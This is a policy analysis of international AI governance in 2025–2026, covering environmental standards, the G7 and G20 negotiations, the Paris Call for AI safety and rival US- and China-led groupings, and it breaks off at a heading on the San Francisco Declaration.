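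A model's carbon footprint depends on where and at what hour it runs, unlike the risks that most AI safety tests measure. A model that helps users in Texas make a pathogen will also help users in Norway, so both governments can rely on the same test. For carbon footprints, governments can share the formula used to calculate them, but they cannot simply accept each other's results for the same model.

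The committees have moved more slowly on AI itself. SC 42 has produced a technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 20226, which gives guidance but sets no requirements that an auditor could check. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has a general method for assessing digital products over their whole life, from raw materials to disposal, and has published advice on applying such methods to AI. Governments have not fought openly over this technical work, probably because none of these documents requires companies to cut their emissions or even publish them.

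#### What the AI Act requires

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document how much energy a model consumes. A provider that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing power used. The documentation goes to the AI Office on request, so the public may never see it. Providers of most open-source models are exempt.

Article 40 also requires the Commission to request standards on reducing the energy use of high-risk systems and on developing general-purpose models efficiently. The 2025 request covered neither, so providers must record energy use but have no harmonised standard for doing so.

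The gap could make developers' energy figures impossible to compare. Suppose a model's final training run used 20 gigawatt-hours (GWh), and failed runs and experiments used another 30. Cooling and other overheads add 20%, bringing the total to 60 GWh. For identical work, one developer might report 20 GWh and another 60, and both figures would be defensible.

The Commission must report by August 2028 on progress towards standards for energy-efficient models, and consider whether binding measures are needed. The EU thus supports environmental standards in principle, but has given them a lower priority than standards on bias or cybersecurity. JTC 21 was already late with its other work, and adding an eleventh subject would have delayed it further, so environmental standards were put off without any foreign government having to block them.

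### The American instruction to NIST

The AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, along with misinformation and diversity, equity and inclusion. More than 16 months later, NIST has not published the revised framework. Slides from NIST (2026), dated 27 March, list it as future work, and the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still describes the 2023 version as "being revised". Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the 2023 version, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a companion document on critical infrastructure.

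The instruction is mainly about climate as a topic. The plan placed it in a passage on free speech and ideological bias, next to an order to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The administration complained that federal guidance encouraged developers to build political opinions into their models.

The 2023 framework, however, deals with the environment mostly as something AI can damage. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) includes "the environment, and the planet" among the things AI may harm and lists sustainability as a core concept of responsible AI, but doesn't mention climate change. Under another part of the framework, organisations should assess and document the environmental impact of training and managing their models. NIST could keep both passages if it reads the instruction literally, but it will probably remove them if it reads the instruction in the spirit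 of the administration's energy policy. Its choice will show whether the US government objects only to the term "climate change" or to any coverage of the environment.

Other countries have a stake in that choice because NIST writes zero drafts for international standards. The draft on documenting datasets and models is the natural place for an energy figure. If it has no such field, delegations that want one will have to propose an amendment and win support for it in committee.

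#### Kratsios in New Delhi

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, stated the political objection most fully in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he listed climate and equity among "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy and centralised control. He added that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI".

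His speech treated energy as a matter of supply and cost. He noted that AI is expensive for developing countries because of the power and materials it needs, and offered American financing to help them. He also compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought the world had abandoned out of fear.

Kratsios also criticised AI policy that concentrates on "safety and speculative risks", and contrasted the American approach with "imposing global standards". He announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative in the same speech, so he didn't oppose all standards, but he wanted industry to lead them and countries to choose whether to adopt them. Most of his objections would still have applied to an AI safety treaty that didn't mention climate.

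Since that speech, the administration has become more willing to deal with dangerous capabilities, through the June order on cyber testing and the September accord with AI companies. It has not softened its position on climate in the same way. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to support an International Court of Justice ruling on states' climate duties. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those that voted against, according to UN Guyana's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling*.

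### How the UN resolution lost its energy and water wording

The dispute also arose over a shared text about AI at the UN Environment Assembly, where all 193 UN members meet in Nairobi. *Kenya champions sustainable AI in draft resolution for UN Environment Assembly* (Naliaka, 2025) describes the draft that Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, presented in October 2025. The draft covered AI's whole life cycle, from mining and manufacturing through energy use to disposal.

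Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) covers negotiations that began on 1 December. One passage encouraged water efficiency in AI infrastructure and other ways to reduce the effects of its water and energy use. Many delegates called this too prescriptive and wanted wording that would not go out of date. Others replied that AI's effects on water and energy were already well documented. A small informal group took on a separate paragraph on promoting "standards, norms, and/or policies" for AI's end-to-end environmental sustainability.

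Climate Home News, whose article other sites have reprinted, gives the most detailed account of the deletions. It reported from annotated drafts that Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to delete a reference to AI systems "across their lifecycle", while Kenya, Norway, Colombia and the EU wanted to keep it. Negotiators removed every mention of the life cycle, as well as earlier references to water and energy consumption. Climate Home News did not name the countries that opposed the water and energy references, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin did not identify the delegates who found them too prescriptive. The published evidence ties Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates only to the life-cycle wording, though it is reasonable to guess that they also opposed the water and energy references.

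Funding was at least as hard to agree on. The talks nearly collapsed on 10 December because Saudi Arabia and Iran wanted funding to come mainly from developed countries, while the UK and the EU wanted it from all sources. *UNEA-7 Highlights* (Kantai, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) still listed the text as unfinished business on 11 December. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement later that day, according to *Draft resolutions and decisions clustering* (2025), a status list from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

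The Assembly adopted the resolution on 12 December. It encourages states to use AI to benefit the environment and to minimise AI's environmental impacts. It also asks UNEP to write a report on the benefits, risks and impacts, if resources allow, and to help states exchange knowledge voluntarily. Other provisions concern environmental data and support for developing countries. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary of the result does not include the paragraph on standards.

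Supporters accepted the resolution's weaker text. The Council of the European Union's *Seventh session of the United Nations Environment Assembly (UNEA-7)* (2025) acknowledges that the resolution was less ambitious than Kenya's proposal but says it gave UNEP a clear mandate. The EU co-sponsored the resolution because its final text was among those closest to EU priorities. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment* also welcomed it. Kenya is a founding member of the coalition, which France, UNEP and the ITU launched earlier that year.

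Other resolutions also lost climate wording. The Council of the European Union's *Assessment of UNEA-7* notes that the resolution on coral reefs lost most of its references to climate change after strong resistance from several countries. This suggests that some of the opposition to climate wording had little to do with AI.

The United States took no part in this bargaining. Nation's *Washington breaks with UNEA-7, says assembly has strayed from core mandate* (2025) reports that the US delegation told the closing session it had decided "to step back from negotiations" on every text. It then dissociated itself from all 11 resolutions, all three decisions and the ministerial declaration. The delegation complained of "climate change theater", language on gender, unfunded new tasks for UNEP, and the length and number of the resolutions, but it never singled out the AI text.

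### Would leaving climate out win agreement?

Each step in the argument for leaving environmental harm out of AI safety standards is weaker than it looks. The argument, which may tempt some negotiators, is that environmental harm may well be a safety matter, but including it deters some signatories, so removing it would win agreement.

#### Is environmental harm a safety matter?

Environmental harm is plainly a safety issue when an AI system's behaviour causes it. If software at a chemical works opens the wrong valve and poisons a river, any safety engineer would recognise that as a safety failure. The AI Act counts serious harm to the environment as a serious incident, which providers of high-risk systems must report.

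The environmental footprint of a data centre is a different kind of harm from unsafe model behaviour. A safe model uses as much power as a dangerous one of the same size, and a kilowatt-hour used for AI does the same damage as one used to make steel. The people who know most about reducing this footprint work on buildings, chips and power grids. ISO and the IEC already have a separate committee, SC 39, for sustainability and data centres.

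Whether to call AI's environmental footprint a "safety" matter is largely a decision about which officials and experts should deal with it. A government can think emissions are serious and still want to keep them out of a standard for testing models. But people who live beside a data centre's gas turbines may see no reason to separate emissions from the harms models cause, and they have a point, because the same company causes both. A government may reasonably want one set of rules for everything that company does.

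#### Does including it cost signatures?

Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates opposed the life-cycle wording in Nairobi. Because the Assembly there worked by consensus, a few determined states had a lot of influence. They would have had less in a body that votes. The eight countries that opposed the General Assembly's climate resolution made up less than 5% of those that voted or abstained.

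The final statement of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 is the usual example of a text that lost support over climate. It called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI for people and the planet, and welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency on AI's energy impact. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China, India and the EU, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

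The British government said it refused to support the statement because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. The environment had little to do with the refusal, and the UK joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI at the same summit. Dropping sustainability from the statement would therefore not have met the UK's objections.

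The American refusal is harder to interpret, because the administration gave no detailed explanation at the time. In his speech, Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation and argued that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. He also criticised allies for driving reliable power off their grids. Climate probably contributed to the decision, but the administration was three weeks old and disliked international regulation, so it had other reasons to refuse.

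Including the environment can also attract support. Kenya and the EU wanted a text on AI largely because of the environment, and they might have been less interested in a statement that left it out.

#### Does removing it bring governments back?

Weakening the resolution in Nairobi helped persuade Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates to let it pass, though the compromise on funding was also necessary. It did not persuade the United States, whose decisions on whether to sign recent texts show no clear link to their climate wording.

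| Text | Environmental content | American response |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Sustainability in the title and among the priorities | Refused to sign |
| UN Environment Assembly resolution, December 2025 | A general aim of minimising impacts | Dissociated itself |
| Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Energy efficiency, in voluntary terms | Endorsed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No climate commitment | Did not sign |

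The Paris Call is the most direct evidence against the argument, since its drafters left climate out and the United States still stayed away. The Delhi Declaration is also evidence against it, because the United States accepted a text that mentioned AI's energy demands. The wording on energy was about efficiency, which saves money and eases power shortages, and it set no binding limits.

Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and the texts also differed in who wrote them, how much they required and what else was going on between the governments. This administration may refuse a text because it contains climate commitments, but not agree to one just because it leaves them out. If so, a negotiator who wants an American signature should avoid the word "climate" but shouldn't expect much from doing so. It seems to matter more that the arrangement looks voluntary and leaves each government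 in charge of its own rules.

### Bundling the issues or separating them

Negotiators can cover energy and dangerous capabilities in one agreement or in separate ones. Combining them works when governments have different priorities. For example, if government A wants a shared safety test and mildly dislikes energy reporting, while government B wants energy reporting and mildly dislikes the test, each could accept the measure it dislikes in exchange for the one it wants.

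| | Safety test alone | Energy reporting alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Government B | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Neither proposal passes alone, because each would leave one government worse off, but the two together benefit both governments. A similar combination could bring in countries with no frontier developers. A test of whether a model can design a weapon may seem remote to a government whose immediate concern is how much water a foreign company will take from a dry region.

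But if A's dislike of energy reporting rises from −1 to −4, the package is worth −1 to A and fails. Adding energy reporting is riskiest when both governments would have accepted the safety test by itself. If the test were worth 1 to each of them, they could adopt it immediately, but adding energy reporting would make the deal fail. The United States is closer to strong dislike of energy reporting than to mild dislike, at least when the reporting comes with talk of climate.

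There are still practical reasons to combine some of the work. The AI Act lets developers estimate energy use from computing power, which it also uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks, so one set of records can serve both purposes. Electricity data might also help governments check each other's promises, because a very large training run draws a lot of power, which is hard to hide completely. However, governments cannot tell from power readings alone what a data centre is computing.

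The practical case for keeping climate and energy out of AI safety standards rests on differences in measurement. The results of a safety test can apply wherever a model is used, while its footprint depends on the site and the grid. The two subjects also need different experts, and SC 42 has too few of its own. Separate standards would also let a government adopt ISO/IEC's method for measuring software emissions without signing anything about AI safety, or sign a safety agreement without adopting the method.

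Environmental groups have good reason to worry that climate will be neglected if it is handled separately from AI safety. Outside the safety agenda, the only results so far are a UN resolution that asks for a report and Canada's voluntary agreement. The EU has not yet made its request for standards. If governments see climate dropped under pressure, they may also push to remove other subjects. The instruction to NIST already covered misinformation and diversity as well as climate.

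The risk is smaller if governments keep working on climate and energy but divide the work between separate standards. SC 42 could keep environmental damage caused by a system's behaviour in its safety standards, while SC 39 and the ITU develop a common method for measuring electricity use, water use and emissions. The EU could then make that method compulsory for models sold in Europe, China could build it into its efficiency rules, and the United States could leave it voluntary. American companies would still have to use it for models they sell in Europe, whatever NIST removes from its own documents.

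## Joint declarations: how many governments sign and what they promise

A joint declaration is a political commitment in which governments, sometimes with companies, state their beliefs and intentions. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed at Bletchley Park that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, but a laboratory could not have tested a model against that statement. A declaration can still start work that leads to a standard, provided it gives a named body a specific task and settles what form the results should take.

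### From a promise to a common format

The G7's Hiroshima process began with a code of conduct for AI developers, which the seven governments published in October 2023. The governments then asked companies to report, through a common questionnaire, how they were applying the code. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the reports. According to 日本時事新聞's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026), reporting formally began in February 2025, and 19 organisations answered in the first round. By October 2026, 31 had answered the second version of the questionnaire. Seven Japanese companies took part each time, so all the net growth came from other countries.

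Joining such a scheme is easier than reporting under it. In May 2026, Clubic's *Ce que les sept grandes puissances numériques ont décidé à Paris* (2026) reported that 56 French companies and organisations had joined, well above the 31 from all countries whose answers were public in October. The companies also describe their own conduct, so readers can compare their claims but not verify them.

The format matters even more for test results. Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same set of hacking tasks. One allows a single attempt at each task and reports a success rate of 12%, while the other allows ten attempts and reports 72%. If the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard, both results imply the same success rate per attempt. But to governments that had only promised to "share results", the two figures would appear contradictory. A form with a box for the number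 of attempts would prevent the confusion.

### Four declarations compared

| | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | 16 companies at first | About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China | Nine governments and nine companies |
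| Risks named | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Severe risks, which each company defines | Security and trustworthiness in general terms | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control |
| What is to be done | Identify shared risks, support research, develop national policies | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | Spread access to AI through voluntary cooperation | Build a common evaluation framework, a standard format and a public repository |
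| By when | Meet again in 2024 | February 2025 | No general deadline | No deadline |
| How it is checked | No check | Outsiders can read the frameworks | No check | National authorities and independent evaluators, without sanctions |

The Seoul commitments were the most precise of the four, but they applied to companies rather than governments. Companies including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to publish its own framework by a set date. Most of the large American developers did so by the deadline or soon afterwards, but several other signatories missed it.

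Governments made a similar promise at the same summit but did less to keep it. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (UK government, 2024). They intended to develop proposals, before the next summit, on the level at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without safeguards. That summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign its final statement.

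In Delhi a year later, the signatories treated safety mainly as a condition for using AI widely. They declared that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to gaining AI's social and economic benefits. On energy, they went no further than voluntary efficiency. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) points to the references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks as a sign of what the United States will accept, since it endorsed this text while rejecting global governance of AI. All the G7 countries signed too, so they could reasonably have been expected to agree at least on voluntary testing among themselves.

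### How the G7 talks failed

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, obtained two joint texts in the first half of the year. The group's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May. Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026) reports that energy was the main point of disagreement with the United States, and that the ministers settled for acknowledging the growing pressure on electricity grids. On safety, they said cautiously that AI models could present "certain risks", which governments would address in a way that favoured innovation. But they named specific kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and the design of chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to Clubic.

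The G7 leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI when they met in Evian from 15 to 17 June. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the technology's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that they also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might give other countries access to advanced American models that Trump had just restricted.

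Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, then proposed a more practical step: a high-level group through which the G7 would test frontier models and share information about risks and incidents. She held ministerial meetings in September and October to win commitments to it. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), citing Politico Europe, reports that she told the French Senate the effort failed because the United States wanted to follow its own approach and was not ready to join a statement with the other six governments. She said it had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment.

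A White House official, speaking anonymously, gave Politico somewhat different reasons. The official called the French plan vaguely defined, worried it would create unnecessary bureaucracy, and pointed to the Super Intelligence Force as the American way of bringing government and industry together.

A request to wait leaves open the possibility of agreeing later, unlike an objection to bureaucracy, which would apply at any date. If the assessment in question is the task force's report, due around the beginning of February 2027, waiting for it would have taken France past the end of its presidency in December 2026. The bureaucracy complaint has some basis, because the G7 already had four groups dealing with parts of the subject, which bring together digital officials, cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and foreign ministries. But France wanted the new group partly because these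 four work separately, and a fast-moving incident with a frontier model could concern all of them at once.

After an online meeting on 20 October, France published a chair's summary instead of a joint statement. A chair's summary is the host's own account of a discussion, which the other governments need not approve and which does not commit them to anything. News reports can make one look like a joint agreement. The next day, Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that the G7 had "agreed" to strengthen cooperation and to consider common methods for assessing AI risks.

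According to 日本時事新聞, the summary covers cybersecurity problems, unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and misuse for cyberattacks or weapons. It also covers measures developers could take before and after releasing a model. For the technical work, it points to existing bodies, including NAAIMES, ISO and the IEC, CEN and CENELEC, and the OECD. It mentions the high-level group only as an option for members to consider.

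Little in that list of dangers conflicts with American policy. US agencies already test models for cyber capabilities, and six American companies had signed an accord on monitoring and outside audits three weeks earlier. The governments disagreed much more about whether a foreign-led group should have any part in organising such work than about which risks to address.

France planned to return to the talks in December. If it fails again, its chances of success will fall, because the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will set the agenda.

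### The Paris Call

On 9 November, 20 days after the failed meeting, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. They agreed on the text of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It covers much of the same work as the G7 group, but the timing does not prove that France designed it as a substitute, since Macron may have been planning the meeting anyway. France no longer needed American consent, because any government or company could sign the text and none could block it by staying out.

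#### Who signed

The first press reports listed six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a fuller list of governments:

- *Governments:* Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- *Companies:* Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

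Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were missing from the early lists. The tenth company on those lists was the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which the Dutch government leaves out without explanation. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), four civil society organisations also signed, including LawZero, the AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

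The nine governments are France and the eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, as Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

Only four G7 members signed the Call once it was taken outside the group. Germany and Italy did not, although Le Hénanff had blamed only the United States for the failure in October. The EU did not sign either, and Al Bayan found no official EU representative among the participants. The EU's absence matters for a text about common evaluation because the Commission's AI Office can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and fine them.

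The companies that signed partly make up for the missing governments. A government that wants to test a model before its release needs the developer's cooperation, and three of these companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, are American. Their signatures give France some of the cooperation that the US government would not, although the confidential American testing framework may limit what the companies can share.

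#### What they promised

The promises in the Call differ a good deal in strength, depending on the verb and the qualifications around it.

| Subject | Wording | What it requires now |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Signatories "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standardised format | Publication, once somebody has written the format |
| Safety standards | Signatories commit to strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Nothing new where no authority has set or recognised one |
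| Shutdown | Developers commit to mechanisms that can halt a model, including during training and internal use | Building the mechanisms |
| Independent testing | Developers commit to support it "as appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements | Largely what each developer already does |
| Incidents | Signatories commit to early warning in general, but only "recognize the value" of a common classification | No particular report to anyone |
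| Whistleblowers | Governments commit to offer confidential channels | Setting up or keeping such channels |

The commitment on safety standards varies most between countries, although it sounds the strictest. A developer in an EU country already has to follow the AI Act, while in a country that relies on voluntary guidance, the authorities may not have recognised any standards for developers to follow. France had wanted the G7 to share information about incidents, but signatories of the Call promise only to explore whether a mechanism for this would help and what it might cover.

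The promise on test results comes closest to producing a standard because the task is definite. The repository could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and the results of stress tests. But the signatories have not specified the format, and no organisation is clearly responsible for writing it. They recognise that NAAIMES "can play" a role in making results comparable. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, listed the United States as a member of the network, so France may still need American cooperation to do the technical work. The Call does not mention ISO or the IEC, although France had named both in its October summary.

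#### Enforcement or formats first

Critics focused on enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thought the Call was too weak, and notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Libnanews (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that such promises "will never work" without regulators to follow up, because they had not worked before.

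The best argument for the Call is that measurement has to come before enforcement, because a regulator cannot apply a limit fairly while each developer reports its own test in its own way. A common format would also help people without enforcement powers, since Global News expects it to cut through companies' cryptic warnings about their own models. It would also suit governments that intend to keep different laws. Libnanews reports that after the meeting Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states might supervise models differently.

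This defence explains why the Call has no fines but not why it has no dates. The companies in Seoul accepted a deadline with no penalty for missing it, and many met it. A date for the first version of the format would have been a small commitment for the signatories, and would have let outsiders see whether anyone was working on it. The defence also doesn't answer Martin-Bariteau's point about who will act on the results. In the EU, a regulator could use a bad result in the repository as grounds for an investigation, while in a country with no AI regulator it might lead only to bad publicity.

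### Does wider agreement mean weaker content?

The Delhi and Paris texts suggest that governments have to choose between many signatures and strong promises. About 90 countries and organisations accepted general language about trustworthy AI, while nine governments accepted a detailed programme on loss of control and weapons. The usual explanation is that a text that needs everyone's consent can only be as strong as its most reluctant signatory will accept.

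Suppose governments rate commitments from 0 to 10 by how demanding they are. Six of seven governments would accept a text rated 6, but the seventh would accept nothing above 2. If all seven have to agree, the text will be rated 2. If the six go ahead alone, it can be rated 6, and it can stay at 6 if 20 more governments with similar views join. Adding governments therefore weakens a text only when one of them will accept less than any existing member would. A group of 29 might avoid this problem, which France encountered in a group of seven.

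The Bletchley Declaration is the clearest counterexample. More than three times as many governments backed it as signed the Paris Call, including the United States and China, and they still agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm. But they promised to do very little about it. The example therefore shows that a large group can agree on which dangers exist, but not that it can agree on demanding commitments.

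The G20, a group of the largest economies, had fewer members than Bletchley had signatories, and its statement contained less about danger. The United States hosted the group's ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. Their statement (G20, 2026) does not mention loss of control, weapons or any other extreme risk. The ministers called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", and affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which AI models best met their needs.

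G20 leaders had also dealt with AI in 2023, under India's presidency. Mehr News' *اجماع کشورهای گروه ۲۰ بر سر تنظیمگری هوش مصنوعی* (2026) contrasts the two texts. In 2023 the leaders recommended an approach that favoured innovation but also stressed safety, human oversight, transparency and accountability. Three years later, ministers from a largely unchanged group focused on research, commercialisation and adoption. The more likely causes of that difference are a different host, which prepares the first draft, and a different government in Washington, since the number of governments can't explain it.

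A text can also attract many signatures because its content is already weak. The ministers in Chapel Hill adopted the Carolina Principles, a set of American proposals for regulating new technologies. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes them as non-binding guidelines that call for sector-by-sector rules and discourage new AI regulators. China and Russia supported them, and so did the EU, which has an AI Act and an AI Office. None of them had to change a law, because the ministers' statement defers to national circumstances and existing legal frameworks. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned at the same meeting of attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination.

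A declaration can also gain signatures after its text is final, when new signatories can no longer weaken it. The published list of governments behind the Paris Call grew from six to nine within about a day, with no change to the wording. The Hiroshima process has a "Friends Group" of 69 countries and the EU, which endorse the spirit of an agreement that seven governments and the EU had already written. Some governments may stay away because joining late gives them less influence over the content.

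When one careless developer could create risks for everyone, who signs a declaration matters more than how many sign. Sierra Leone's signature broadens support for the Paris Call but barely changes the danger from untested models. A signature from Google would commit another leading developer to the same promises.

### From Miami to Manchester

The United States wants G20 leaders to formally adopt the Carolina Principles at their meeting planned for mid-December 2026 in Miami. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, has very different plans. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for safe AI development, as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026) reports.

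Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants the leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards he proposed:

- people stay in control of AI systems and can intervene when something goes wrong;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents;
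- independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks;
- the public benefits, for example through science and medicine.

Burnham based his warning on a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute is "highly uncertain" but believes that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* (2026), the institute also sees no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act.

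His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He recalled that the G20 formed small working groups to agree on principles, which each country then put into effect itself, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). This suits the American position better than France's proposal did, because Washington objects mainly to outside bodies and obligations. Its own accord with AI companies addresses some of the same issues, so it might accept such principles if American institutions applied them. But in 2008 governments had already suffered heavy losses, and central bankers and financial regulators had years of experience in writing rules together, whereas the officials who test AI models have worked together for only about two years.

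The four safeguards would also be hard to fit into the G20's latest text. In Chapel Hill the ministers said nothing about incident reports or independent assessment of developers. They did encourage members to "advance measurement science for AI", and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists standards for AI as one of the statement's six subjects. A British proposal for a common way to measure loss of control could build on that wording without requiring a new regulator. A duty to report incidents would be much harder to agree. In October the United States would not join six allies in a statement on closer cooperation over frontier models, and Britain would also need China and Russia to accept such a duty.

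The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international technical standards before the Miami summit, as a basis for discussion. If the proposals specify test conditions and a form for reporting results, the signatories of the Paris Call could use them for their repository without waiting for the G20 to agree.

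## US-led, Chinese-led and United Nations groupings

Japan and the United Kingdom each joined two AI declarations within about a week in November 2026. The Paris Call is about testing advanced models and publishing the results. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States signed with nine partners, is about protecting the chips, minerals, data centres and ports that AI depends on. China has founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) reports one Chinese institute's view that AI governance now has "two divergent paths", one Chinese and one American.

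### What a standards bloc would require

A bloc gives its members something that outsiders can't easily get and requires something in return. A supply-chain alliance might offer chips and investment, and require members to keep rivals from buying their ports. A standards bloc would accept its members' test results and require them to use the same tests. In its strongest form, it would also require them to reject the other bloc's tests.

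A country can belong to a supply-chain alliance without belonging to a group that shares safety testing methods. A member of the alliance could buy every chip from an approved supplier, train a model on those chips and release it without any safety test, and it would still have kept all its promises to the alliance. A country outside the alliance could run a model on Chinese chips and test it by the same method as a laboratory in London.

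| Grouping | Participants | What it offers | What it requires | Safety standards written so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica (US-led) | 25 signatories in August 2026 | Investment, joint projects, closer ties with Washington | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains and sensitive technology | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (Chinese-led) | 37 signatories | Training, technology partnerships, a vote in its council | Annual contributions from members | None, though it may align technical standards |
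| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | A hearing for every government | Nothing binding | None |

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding text, the Pax Silica Declaration. They agreed to work together on supply chains that run from mineral refining to frontier models, to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, and to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They called trustworthy AI systems essential but didn't say how to test whether a system is trustworthy.

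Membership grew quickly, reaching 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The European Union joined in June, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites the need for secure chip supplies and new business for European companies.

The projects so far also concern physical goods. One is Pax Pass, which would speed trusted partners' AI hardware through Panama by checking cargo in advance, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The State Department has offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three cooperative agreements, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The shipping platform will need common rules for verifying where a chip came from, but those rules won't cover how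 to check a model's behavior.

#### The June statement on regulation

At a second summit in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate text that does deal with regulation, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and expand "secure and trusted" AI. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

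In the statement, the signatories "support", "aim" and "seek", but they don't promise to repeal or avoid any particular law. That wording is softer than the summary in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), which describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government with a strict AI law could sign and argue that its law makes AI trusted. Signing also did not require membership of Pax Silica, since Bahrain signed before the group had admitted it, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

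#### The San Francisco Declaration

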